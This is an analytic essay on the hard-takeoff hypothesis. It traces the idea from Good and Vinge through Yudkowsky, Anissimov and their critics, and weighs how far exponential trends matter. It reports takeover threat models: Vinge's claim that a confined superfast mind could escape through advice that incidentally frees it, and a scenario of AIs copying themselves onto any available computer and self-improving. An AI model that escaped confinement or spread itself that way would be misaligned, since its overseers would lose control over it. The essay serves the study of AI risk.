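# Hard takeoff and the question of exponential progress

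## What hard takeoff means and who argued for it

Hard takeoff is the hypothesis that the first artificial general intelligence could rise from about human level to vastly superhuman ability within hours, weeks or months. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, including research on AI. In a soft takeoff the same rise takes years or decades, so society has time to react.

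Writers define hard takeoff slightly differently. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on an online forum where much of this debate took place, defines it as a takeoff that takes "minutes, days, or months" to produce a system able to control the fate of civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three speeds, which the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, lists as fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A three-month takeoff is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Some people object to defining takeoffs by time and would rather use the amount of work needed to make the systems safe, though that is harder to measure.

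The mechanism behind hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. If each round leads to at least as much further improvement as the one before, progress speeds up, and the result is usually called an intelligence explosion. According to LessWrong, recursive self-improvement could still take years, because the learning algorithm might need more computing power than the available hardware provides, or the AI might need feedback from the real world, which arrives only as fast as events happen.

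Most early believers in hard takeoff were transhumanists, people who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits. Those who expected smarter-than-human intelligence and wanted to steer how it came about called themselves singularitarians. Many of them also expected molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology in which machines would build large products by placing molecules in exact positions. They thought it could let a new intelligence gain physical power almost as fast as its intelligence grew.

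### Good's paragraph and Vinge's essay

The idea is older than the movement. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the line in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments on the subject. He finds a first description of an intelligence explosion in a 1959 report by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing.

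The widely cited version came six years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

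The whole argument takes up a few lines of a long monograph that is mostly about memory, meaning and networks of neurons. Good drew no trend line and did not say how long the explosion would take, so his wording allows for a week or a generation. He came closest to discussing the gap between human-level intelligence and ultraintelligence in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He offered this as a hunch and gave no calculation. Hard takeoff needs something like this to be true, because it requires the step from human level to far above it to be small.

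Good's monograph opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but conceded that the value might be negative. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, most likely with a very large artificial neural network. He was wrong about the date, but his guess about the design has held up much better. The film director Stanley Kubrick consulted him for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

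Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its name. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote about it at greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. There he credits the word to a recollection of a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and expected only a glut of technical riches without it.

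Vinge's essay makes two arguments that later readers have often conflated. One is about when superhuman intelligence will arrive. He listed four routes to it: a computer, a large network that "wakes up" along with its users, a very close link between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Largely for that reason, he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

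The other is about what happens next. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to support his answer, chiefly the rise of humankind. Natural selection tests changes by whether animals live or die. Humans can run "what ifs" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a comparable gap between itself and us, and he saw no reason why it would not also make still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after that. His question introduced the time scale of hard takeoff, which Good's paragraph had left open.

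He also distinguished two kinds of superintelligence that people tend to lump together. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running faster, while "strong superhumanity" would be a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind run very fast might live a thousand years without arriving at a single human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind.

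Vinge also described how he could be wrong. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally assume. If so, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and there might never be a runaway. In his version of the argument, a break in the hardware trend would remove the reason to expect the first superhuman mind on any particular schedule, and perhaps the reason to expect one at all.

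### The singularitarian circle

Vinge's readers found one another by email. The extropians were transhumanists who followed Max More's philosophy and expected great advances in computing, longevity and nanotechnology. One of them, Mark Potts, writing as Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. The word later narrowed to mean an activist who tries to bring a Singularity about safely.

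In September 1998 the extropians' mailing list spent two weeks discussing Vinge's idea. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) contains fifteen of the messages. In the first, the programmer Hal Finney asked whether humans could understand posthumans. The economist Robin Hanson wrote four of the fifteen, and Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote two each. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, became the best-known advocate of hard takeoff. Hanson became one of its most persistent critics, so some of the sharpest objections came from inside the same small circle of acquaintances. The two argued for years, and Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues eventually published the debate as a book, with chapters on hard takeoff and on nanotechnology.

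Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. It first worked on "friendly AI", the design of systems whose goals would stay good for people, and on predicting how fast technology would develop. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, a much more pessimistic view than was typical of the extropian list.

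Michael Anissimov was the circle's most active popular writer. World of Weird Things' *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011), a hostile blog post, places him at the Singularity Institute. He ran a blog named Accelerating Future, and Wood (2008), in a piece also titled *Accelerating Future*, recommended several of its articles to his own readers. In one, Anissimov defended molecular nanotechnology step by step against the physicist Richard Jones, and in another he chided the less careful advocates of "Singularity-style thinking". His strong confidence in nanotechnology and his impatience with careless allies matter for what he and others later claimed about exponential curves.

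Nanotechnology had joined these expectations well before Anissimov. The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced molecular manufacturing to a general audience in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which Vinge discussed in 1993. Vinge noted that Drexler also expected superhuman intelligence in the near future. Drexler thought people could safely confine such a mind with rules or physical barriers and use its results, but Vinge disagreed. He argued that a confined mind that thought a million times faster than its captors would, over years of its own time, come up with helpful advice that incidentally set it free.

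The two ideas fit together because each seemed to remove an obstacle to the other. A machine that improves its own software still has to wait for factories, shipments and human labor before it can do much in the physical world. Drexler's followers imagined a nanofactory, a desktop-sized system that could make almost any product, including more nanofactories. Such a system would eliminate much of that waiting. Designing one looked like a huge engineering job, but a superhuman engineer might do it quickly. Still, either claim could be true without the other. An AI might rapidly become far more intelligent in a world where nobody can build a nanofactory, and it would then have to act through ordinary industry and people.

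### Kurzweil and the public meaning of "the Singularity"

Most people outside this circle met the Singularity through the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His central contrast is between an "intuitive linear" view of progress, which he thinks most forecasters hold, and a "historical exponential" view. On the second view, Kurzweil writes, the twenty-first century will bring on the order of twenty thousand years of progress at today's rate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, says he predicts from this view that an AI will be able to do everything any human can by 2029, and that merging with machines will multiply human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. The same account says Kurzweil offers his "law of accelerating returns" as proof that all this is inevitable.

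Kurzweil's dates describe a soft takeoff, since he puts about sixteen years between the human-level machine and the event he calls the Singularity. Outsiders understandably missed the difference between his forecast and hard takeoff, because both were called the Singularity and presented at the same conference. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit together at Stanford in 2006, and it ran as the Singularity Institute's annual conference until 2012.

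The critics come from many fields. Vinge had already acknowledged the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued against thinking machines. Jones, the physicist whom Anissimov answered, wrote about nanotechnology for a special report on the Singularity from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* after reading Kurzweil's book. The novelist Charles Stross, who had written fiction about the Singularity, published an essay against it in June 2011. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his forecast, which rejects both hard and slow takeoffs. Anissimov wrote a rebuttal, the blogger Alex Knapp sided with Stross, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel sided with Anissimov. Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2*, which followed the dispute, also names the molecular biologist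 Athena Andreadis as a skeptic and reports that Knapp apologised for using the phrase "magical thinking".

Many critics treat the growth curve as the central issue. A post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes Singularity theory as "basically a claim about the growth rate of machine intelligence". Some of those criticized reply that the critics have the wrong target. Yudkowsky (2007) attributed smooth exponential curves to one school of Singularity thought, "accelerating change", and treated the intelligence explosion as a different school. *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity* (2009), a skeptic's blog post, reports that Anissimov took up the same division early that year. In a book chapter on the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser (2012) warned readers that the word "singularity" is associated with several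 popular claims he would not defend. He argued instead that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow it.

If they are right, discrediting every one of Kurzweil's charts would not weaken the case for hard takeoff. The founding texts only partly support this reply. Good's paragraph doesn't depend on a growth curve, but Vinge used one to estimate his dates. An explosion is also a kind of growth, so anyone who predicts one has to assume something about how much each round of improvement adds to the next, even if they never mention the history of technology.

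## The argument that exponential progress is beside the point

The argument goes back to a short piece Yudkowsky published in September 2007. He was annoyed that people kept combining three separate ideas into what he called "Singularity paste". He named a school of thought for each idea and gave each school a fairly modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school of thought. Its core claim is that technological advances help produce further advances, so change speeds up and people who take the "intuitive linear" view underestimate it. Its strong claim is that technology also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period, as computing power does when it doubles every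 two years.

Vinge is the advocate of the event horizon school, which Yudkowsky named after the boundary of a black hole. Human brains have produced all technology so far, and the school's core claim is that a future with better minds in it will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Similarly, a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

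Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, applies to any technology that improves intelligence. People with brain implants that made them smarter, for example, would probably use them to design the next generation of implants. The strong claim is that this loop "goes FOOM", like a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it reaches physical limits.

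The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky says the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. That forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim that no one can predict what such minds will do. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress should be much faster than Moore's law once the researchers think at the speed of transistors. The strong event horizon and explosion claims also contradict each other, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. Anyone who says that intelligence will surge to its physical limits is predicting what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives, and if the strong event horizon claim is true, no one can make such a prediction.

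The most important words in the piece for this debate come near the end of the explosion claim, where he writes that the chain reaction runs "not necessarily on a smooth exponential pathway". An average above one allows a very uneven path. Some improvements might lead nowhere while another leads to ten more, and one round of work might take an hour and the next a month. If the rounds get steadily shorter, growth is faster than any exponential. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, describes a fast takeoff in which capabilities double in a month, then in a week, then in a day. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2008 passage that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes. Moore's law is exponential now, he wrote, and it would be "really odd" if it stayed that way with improving computers doing the research. In his view, then, a hard takeoff would break the exponential curve.

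Critics had some excuse for missing this. In *Singular Simplicity*, written for the same IEEE special report as Jones's article, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) introduced the singularity as simply the idea of exponential growth worked through to its logical conclusion. Kurzweil mixed the schools too. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained the word by analogy with the event horizon of a black hole, but added that seeing past it is difficult rather than impossible. He more or less had to add that, since he was publishing forecasts, with dates, of what lay beyond it. He was responding to Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. In a much later discussion on Kelly's newsletter, a reply to a reader concedes that an "old fashioned singularity was not about exponentials" but about a phase transition.

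### What Anissimov argued

In his posts and comments from 2007 to 2011, Anissimov used arguments that did not rely on exponential curves. By 2010 he was the Singularity Institute's media director, and *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010) describes him scolding transhumanists who expected technology to solve every problem for them.

Anissimov's clearest statement of the argument is a 2009 reply to Stross, which Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* quotes at length. He calls the Singularity "very likely" for any species that survives long enough to be able to enhance its own intelligence. He gives two reasons, neither of which relies on a growth curve: people can engineer and enhance intelligence, and early forms of the technologies for doing so already exist. Even if qualitatively higher intelligence proves impossible, he says, copying minds as software or linking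 brains through computers would by itself multiply every capacity that depends on human thought by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, if not far more. He doesn't say where those numbers come from.

In the comments under the same article, he wrote that many singularitarians find it "entirely plausible that a successful Singularity will never occur". This is hard to reconcile with "very likely", unless by "successful" he meant a Singularity that turns out well for people.

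Anissimov drew a similar distinction after *Nanotechnology and the singularitarians*, in which Jones described radical nanotechnology as part of a singularitarian "belief-package". Anissimov replied in the comments that molecular nanotechnology and runaway intelligence are "two entirely distinct things", and that he was not invoking a superintelligence to solve nanotechnology's problems. He said that Kurzweil had "hijacked" the word singularitarian, which had meant only someone who encourages the pursuit of smarter-than-human intelligence. He also denied any leaning toward technological determinism, although *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity* reports that he described himself as a determinist. This is somewhat relevant here because a determinist has more reason than most people to trust a trend line.

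Anissimov treated the two claims as separate but combined them in his scenarios. Munkittrick, a writer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes a January 2011 passage in which Anissimov says advanced AIs could copy themselves onto any available computer, improve their own designs, run automated experiments in parallel and develop self-replicating technologies, including molecular nanotechnology.

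Anissimov gives reasons that don't involve growth curves, but he doesn't argue that the curves are irrelevant. Thomas McCabe came closer to that argument on SL4, a singularitarian mailing list. In *Singularity Objections*, McCabe (2008) wrote that the case for believing AI may be near "does not depend on Ray Kurzweil's predictions". But the case he then made relied heavily on the growth in computing power that Kurzweil had charted. He wrote that the top supercomputers might already match the brain by some estimates, that comparable machines would be cheap within a few decades, and that engineers expected Moore's law to last at least another ten years.

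Skeptics complained that their opponents kept changing which arguments critics were supposed to answer. When the Futurisms blog of The New Atlantis criticized transhumanism in 2009, Yudkowsky challenged its writers to name one paper from their side that dealt with advanced transhumanist authors, "specifically not Ray Kurzweil". They replied that Kurzweil outsold everyone Yudkowsky had named and had been given a place of honor at the latest Singularity Summit. Jones had defended his own choice of target in much the same way. Kurzweil's prominence is a fair reason to write about him, but criticizing him does not answer the argument for an intelligence explosion.

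### The argument as premises

Put together from these writings, the case for hard takeoff needs something like eight premises.

1. People will eventually build an AGI.
2. An AGI is software, so anyone with enough computers can copy it, speed it up or edit it.
3. AI research is one of the jobs an AGI can do, so it can work on its own successors.
4. Each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and this continues until the system is far above human level.
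5. A round of improvement takes hours or days, and not years.
6. The laws of physics allow machines that build large products by placing molecules in exact positions.
7. Such a machine can make a copy of itself quickly and from cheap materials.
8. Someone can design and build the first such machine without decades of experiments.

Premises 1 to 5 lead to a very fast rise in intelligence, and premises 6 to 8 lead to a very fast rise in production. The argument for the full scenario requires all eight.

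None of the premises is about whether past technology followed an exponential curve, so the singularitarians are right to that extent. But Anissimov's two reasons support only the first three premises. Someone could agree that intelligence can be engineered, and that the tools exist in early form, and still expect each round of improvement to yield less than the last or to take five years. The step from "AGI is possible" to "hard takeoff" depends mostly on premises 4 and 5.

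If the premises about AGI hold and the others do not, there is still a hard takeoff in intelligence, but the AI can act only as fast as existing laboratories and factories allow.

If molecular manufacturing worked but self-improvement did not take off, people would be running the nanofactories. Futurismic, discussing Anissimov's view of desktop fabricators, suggests that the machines could spread among consumers startlingly fast, since each one can make more. That would upend manufacturing, and probably warfare, but it wouldn't count as a hard takeoff because no superhuman mind would be involved. It might still bring a hard takeoff closer. McCabe expected molecular nanotechnology to supply massive computing power and a thorough map of the brain, which would make AGI easier to build.

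A superhuman engineer would in turn make premise 8, about designing the first machine, more believable, but it could do nothing for premise 6, because no amount of intelligence changes what physics allows. Anissimov could therefore fairly say that he wasn't using superintelligence to rescue nanotechnology, as long as he had separate grounds for thinking nanotechnology possible. In 2007 he told a critic that one either accepts the possibility of molecular manufacturing or does not. The critic, a rhetorician, replied in *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (2007) that it was of course logically possible, but so were countless other outcomes, and asked "So what?" The reply is rude but has a point, because a forecast of hard takeoff needs premise 6 to be probable, not just possible.

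A milder version of the case survives even if premise 5 fails. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That progress would not have to happen within hours to bring new weapons and hard decisions faster than institutions are used to handling them.

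### Arrival, speed and physical power

People use the word "exponential" in discussing three different questions: when AGI will arrive, how fast it will improve afterwards, and what it will be able to do in the physical world. Past growth is much more relevant to some of these questions than to others.

Exponential progress matters most for the arrival date. Vinge relied on the steady hardware curve when he estimated his dates, and several others did the same. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, set out a typical version of the argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). In it, Moore's law makes human-level processors cheap by, for example, 2040. Cheap processors lead to human-level AI within another thirty years, and human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, so the explosion comes by 2070. Only the first step depends on the exponential curve. The step from human-level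 AI to an explosion depends on two other claims, that people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and that evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research. The AI researcher François Chollet, a skeptic, makes the same distinction in *The Singularity is not coming*. He presents the self-improving loop as the core of the theory, and the "exponential" rate of scientific progress as its advocates' reason for expecting the loop within a few decades.

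This could be a much larger concession than it sounds. If AGI needs a thousand times today's computing power, and computing power doubles every two years, the wait is about twenty years. If computing power instead grows by today's amount every two years, the wait is about two thousand years. McCabe allowed for this, writing that the Singularity would be a worthwhile goal even if it took thousands of years, but most people would take a wait that long to mean it isn't coming.

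How fast an AGI would improve after it arrives depends mainly on how much each round of its self-improvement adds and how long a round takes. Historical growth curves reflect the work of human researchers, whose brains stayed about the same from one decade to the next. The table classifies cases by the shape of past progress and the strength of self-improvement. Self-improvement is at the critical level when each improvement leads, on average, to one more of similar size.

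| | Self-improvement above the critical level | Self-improvement below the critical level |
|---|---|---|
| **Past progress exponential** | AGI comes relatively soon. A hard takeoff follows if the rounds are short. | AGI comes relatively soon and gives research a boost, which fades. No explosion. |
| **Past progress linear** | AGI comes late, possibly very late. A hard takeoff can still follow. | AGI comes late, if at all. No explosion. |

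The columns differ in whether there is an explosion, and the rows differ in the date. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the left-hand column, and in principle he could be right in either row. Many skeptics belong in the upper right. One of them, in Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, grants that computing power is growing exponentially but thinks nature is "against" fast takeoffs because the most interesting algorithmic problems need so much computing. *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity* similarly rates accelerating change the most convincing of Yudkowsky's schools and the intelligence explosion the flakiest, since most discoveries have needed experiment and tinkering as well as thought.

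The left-hand column includes more than hard takeoff. If each improvement leads to 1.1 others, the number of improvements per round doubles in a little over seven rounds. Doubling then takes about a week if a round takes a day, and about seven years if a round takes a year.

### Where the past still counts

The table makes independence look cleaner than it is. Past growth could tell us something about takeoff speed in at least three ways.

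One of these arguments relies on precedent. In a long dispute with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would probably transform the world along a gradual exponential curve, because other technologies did. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a graph of British economic output, on which the Industrial Revolution is hard to find. Individual inventions are usually hard to find on such graphs too. If even the steam engine produced no visible jump, it seems odd to expect one from AI.

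Yudkowsky can answer that no earlier invention did research, so the precedents lack the feedback loop he is concerned with. I think this is a good reply to the claim that history rules out a hard takeoff, but a weaker one to the milder claim that history should lower our confidence in one. Many inventions looked revolutionary to their inventors, and the record is evidence about how long such inventions take to have large effects.

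We can also learn about returns to research from past growth, but only if we know how much research produced it. Suppose that AI capability doubles every year. Each doubling takes more and more work if the number of researchers also doubles every year, but not if that number stays the same. The two histories have the same capability curve but support opposite conclusions about premise 4. Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff speeds, uses past progress in roughly this way. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2024), he guesses that better software, which for him means everything except computing power, drove about half of AI progress over the previous five years. An AGI could work on software without waiting for new chips, so he thinks the pace of software progress might rise dramatically once AI can do all the research.

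So criticism of growth assumptions may be relevant after all. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the hypothesis "rests on implausible growth assumptions", by which he means assumptions about self-improving machines. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* also treats the theory as one about self-improving machines. Proponents therefore can't answer either criticism by saying that they don't rely on Kurzweil's charts.

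### Hardware overhang

The remaining connection between past growth and takeoff speed is computer hardware. Sandberg and Carl Shulman, who was then at the Singularity Institute, presented it at a conference in October 2010. They asked how much spare computing power would be available when the first AGI worked, a surplus usually called a hardware overhang.

If hardware is the limiting factor for AGI, researchers will build the first AGI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. It will need something like the largest computer in the world, leaving little capacity for extra copies. Any intelligence explosion will have to wait for more hardware, and at first it will grow only about as fast as Moore's law.

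If software is the bottleneck for AGI, hardware will keep improving for years after it is good enough. By the time somebody has the missing idea, computers will be far more powerful than one AGI needs. Their project could then run many copies at once, or a faster or bigger version, which makes a sudden intelligence explosion possible.

Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and that the software for AGI arrives ten years after a given budget can first buy enough hardware to run one copy. Ten years is five doublings, so the same budget runs 32 copies on the first day. It would run only one if hardware had stayed flat, and six if hardware had grown in a straight line, adding the original amount every two years. After a twenty-year delay, it would run 1,024 copies with exponential growth, eleven with straight-line growth and one with flat hardware. The shape of hardware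 growth before AGI therefore affects how abruptly things can move afterward, so the claim that takeoff doesn't depend on exponential trends at all is overstated.

Sandberg suspected that software was the real constraint. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He thought the necessary insights were rare and came one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten. He and Shulman concluded that an early singularity should be fairly gradual and a late one very sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth one.

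Skeptics who point to decades of disappointing AI on ever faster computers have a good argument that AGI is far off, but by Sandberg's reasoning they also have an argument that it will arrive abruptly. He considered an abrupt arrival the dangerous case, because societies would be unprepared and developers would have little time to make the system docile. He raised the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law, but questioned whether anyone would want to.

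The overhang argument has limits. Thirty-two copies would add little to a field that employs thousands of people, unless each copy is much faster or better than a human researcher. Extra copies increase the initial boost, but they don't determine whether each improvement leads to further ones. An early AGI might also find more efficient algorithms and so run more copies on the hardware it already has, which would make the takeoff sharper than the soft one Sandberg expected. Sandberg himself remarked that software advances often bring bigger jumps than hardware advances, which makes this more likely.

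The answer that a developer could run one copy if hardware stopped improving also assumes that creating an AGI takes no more computing than running it. Current AI systems take far more computation to train than a single copy takes to run, so a developer who has just finished training one already has the machines to run a great many copies. This surplus of computing power would exist even if chips had stopped improving years before. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes the related point that starting millions of AI instances is much cheaper than training millions of employees.

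Once the AGI has filled the spare machines, more hardware has to come from the physical world. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a later assessment of Yudkowsky's schools, treats this as decisive. It cites Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information. It argues that more thinking takes more energy and that an AI needs years to build power supplies, and concludes that the accelerating change school was right. One commenter replied that the physical limits are so far above existing computers that they hardly matter, and another that it is too early to say which school was right. The first commenter has the stronger argument about Landauer's limit, since a very high limit tells us little about how fast computing will approach it. The worry about power supplies is more serious, and it doesn't depend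 on Landauer's limit.

### From intelligence to physical power

Kelly had raised a broader form of that worry in late 2008, under the name "thinkism". He accepted that machines might become smarter than people, but rejected the idea that intelligence alone solves problems. He wrote that nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run fast, but people have to check it against living cells, which work at their own pace.

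*Think Twice* (2013), a singularitarian reply, argues that an AI could speed up experiments by running each one faster, running it more efficiently, running many in parallel, and choosing better ones. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. The essay also lists inventions that came long after people had the materials for them. The ancient Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, which first flew in 1783, and lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anyone used a microscope to discover cells.

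These examples suggest that a cleverer observer could get more out of existing knowledge, but they are a selected sample. We know about the balloon because somebody eventually thought of it, so the list can't show how many of today's open problems need only a clever idea, as the balloon did, and how many need new equipment such as a collider. The essay's best example of fast research is the Second World War, which brought radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. The essay estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than before, and acknowledges that this figure is subjective. A fourfold speedup would shorten a twenty-year program to five years, which is impressive but far short of a hard takeoff.

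A nanofactory is supposed to close that gap, and the number of nanofactories could grow exponentially regardless of historical trends. If one machine can build a second in a fixed time, the two can build two more in the next period, and the four can build four more. After ten periods there are 1,024. Bacteria in a dish multiply in the same way, and we can predict this without data on past populations. The growth is exponential because each copy can make more copies, and it stops when the machines run short of material, energy or room. So a person can consistently reject every historical exponential trend and still expect nanofactories to multiply exponentially, but they have to defend the claim that such a machine can exist and can copy itself.

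Anissimov and Jones disagreed about the economics of this. Jones pointed out that a product can cost as little as its raw materials only if the factory costs almost nothing. In the semiconductor industry, capital costs had kept rising as the technology advanced, and he couldn't see what would reverse the trend short of a "deus ex machina". Anissimov replied that chip-making equipment is expensive because it can't reproduce itself, whereas a machine that copies itself from sunlight and common materials would have a tiny capital cost.

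In this exchange the skeptic, Jones, was the one extrapolating a trend. Anissimov answers that extrapolation well, because a trend among machines that cannot replicate is weak evidence about machines that can. But Jones had also said that capital costs mostly reflect the research and development behind the equipment, and replication doesn't make that cheaper. Replication would make the second nanofactory nearly free, but developing the first would still take money and years of work.

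## Objections about minds, motives and belief

Some skeptics reject the case for hard takeoff without mentioning growth curves. They argue that nobody will build the kind of mind it requires, that a machine can't become much more intelligent by working on itself, or that people believe in the Singularity for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

### Stross and the serving hand

Stross wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* in June 2011 because readers of his novel *Accelerando* kept assuming he believed in the singularity. He begins the essay, which CodeProject has republished, by admitting that he can't prove a hard takeoff won't happen and is only guessing at the odds.

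Stross thinks human-equivalent AI, Vinge's expected route to superhuman AI, is unlikely because nobody has a use for it. He argues that human intelligence grew out of human bodies and lasted because it helped primates survive. A company that spends heavily on a machine wants work out of it, so its engineers will leave out sleep, laziness, emotional instability and motives of the machine's own. For example, Stross doesn't want a self-driving car that argues with him about the destination. He also expects an ethical obstacle, since switching off a conscious program might be murder, and governments might restrict such research as they restrict research on human embryos.

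He instead expects increasingly attentive machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He borrows a design from fellow novelist Karl Schroeder, in which an AI's sense of self is fixed on the person it serves, so it treats that person's needs as its own. He writes that such a machine would be no more likely to bootstrap itself to higher intelligence than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride away.

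Stross disputes the premises that people will build an AGI and that it will work on its own successors. His case against the first is weak, because an AGI needs no human drives. A machine that could do any intellectual job without sleeping or becoming moody is just what his imagined buyers would pay for. One reader commented under the essay that Stross had considered only AI modeled on humans.

His case against self-improvement is better, but it assumes that a machine would have to want to improve itself, when it would be enough for its owner to want it to. A machine that only serves its owner, but is good at programming, will write better AI software if given that job.

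Anissimov replied that plenty of people wanted what Stross said nobody would want. The New Atlantis quotes him saying that he and his allies wanted AIs that try to bootstrap themselves, that they would build them whether Stross liked it or not, and that if one country shut them down they would go to another. The magazine's blogger compared this to the logic of totalitarian movements. Anissimov's reply is enough to rebut the claim that nobody would build such an AI, since one capable group is enough. It doesn't show that the group would succeed, and it makes Stross's talk of regulation more plausible, because governments tend to pay attention to people who say they will move abroad to avoid the law.

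Stross also discusses uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer. He concedes that it may be possible but expects a religious war over it, because a working upload would contradict the belief in an immortal soul. Uploading matters here because it would produce human-level software with human ambitions, without anyone having designed an intelligence. Religious opposition might delay this, but to prevent it, opponents would have to succeed in every country with the equipment.

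### Do machines need to think as we do?

Alex Knapp, who wrote about technology for *Forbes*, sided with Stross. Anissimov had argued that engineers could work around the gaps in what we know about human thought. In the passage that Futurismic quotes, Knapp called this "magical thinking", the phrase he later apologised for. He argued that nobody could yet quantify the difference between human and machine intelligence, so nobody knew what a workaround would have to achieve. He wrote that apes, octopuses, dolphins and parrots all reason to some degree, but their intelligence differs from ours in kind and not just in level. According to a summary by IEET, the institute Munkittrick wrote for, Knapp also expected even a human-level AI to lack the independence, motivation and breadth to bootstrap itself.

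Anissimov asked whether anyone had needed to copy a bird to fly, or a horse to build a car. In IEET's paraphrase, Goertzel answered similarly that human-level general intelligence does not have to work or develop the way human intelligence did, and that a friendly superintelligence was probable with enough research.

The bird comparison shows that engineers don't have to copy the brain. It is less effective against Knapp's complaint about measurement, because early aviators knew what flying was and could tell when they were doing it. Nobody in 2011 had an equally clear test for general intelligence, and Hanson similarly complained that the word "intelligence" was as vague as "betterness". But Knapp's animal examples also weaken his own argument, because if several very different brains can all reason, reasoning doesn't depend on one particular design.

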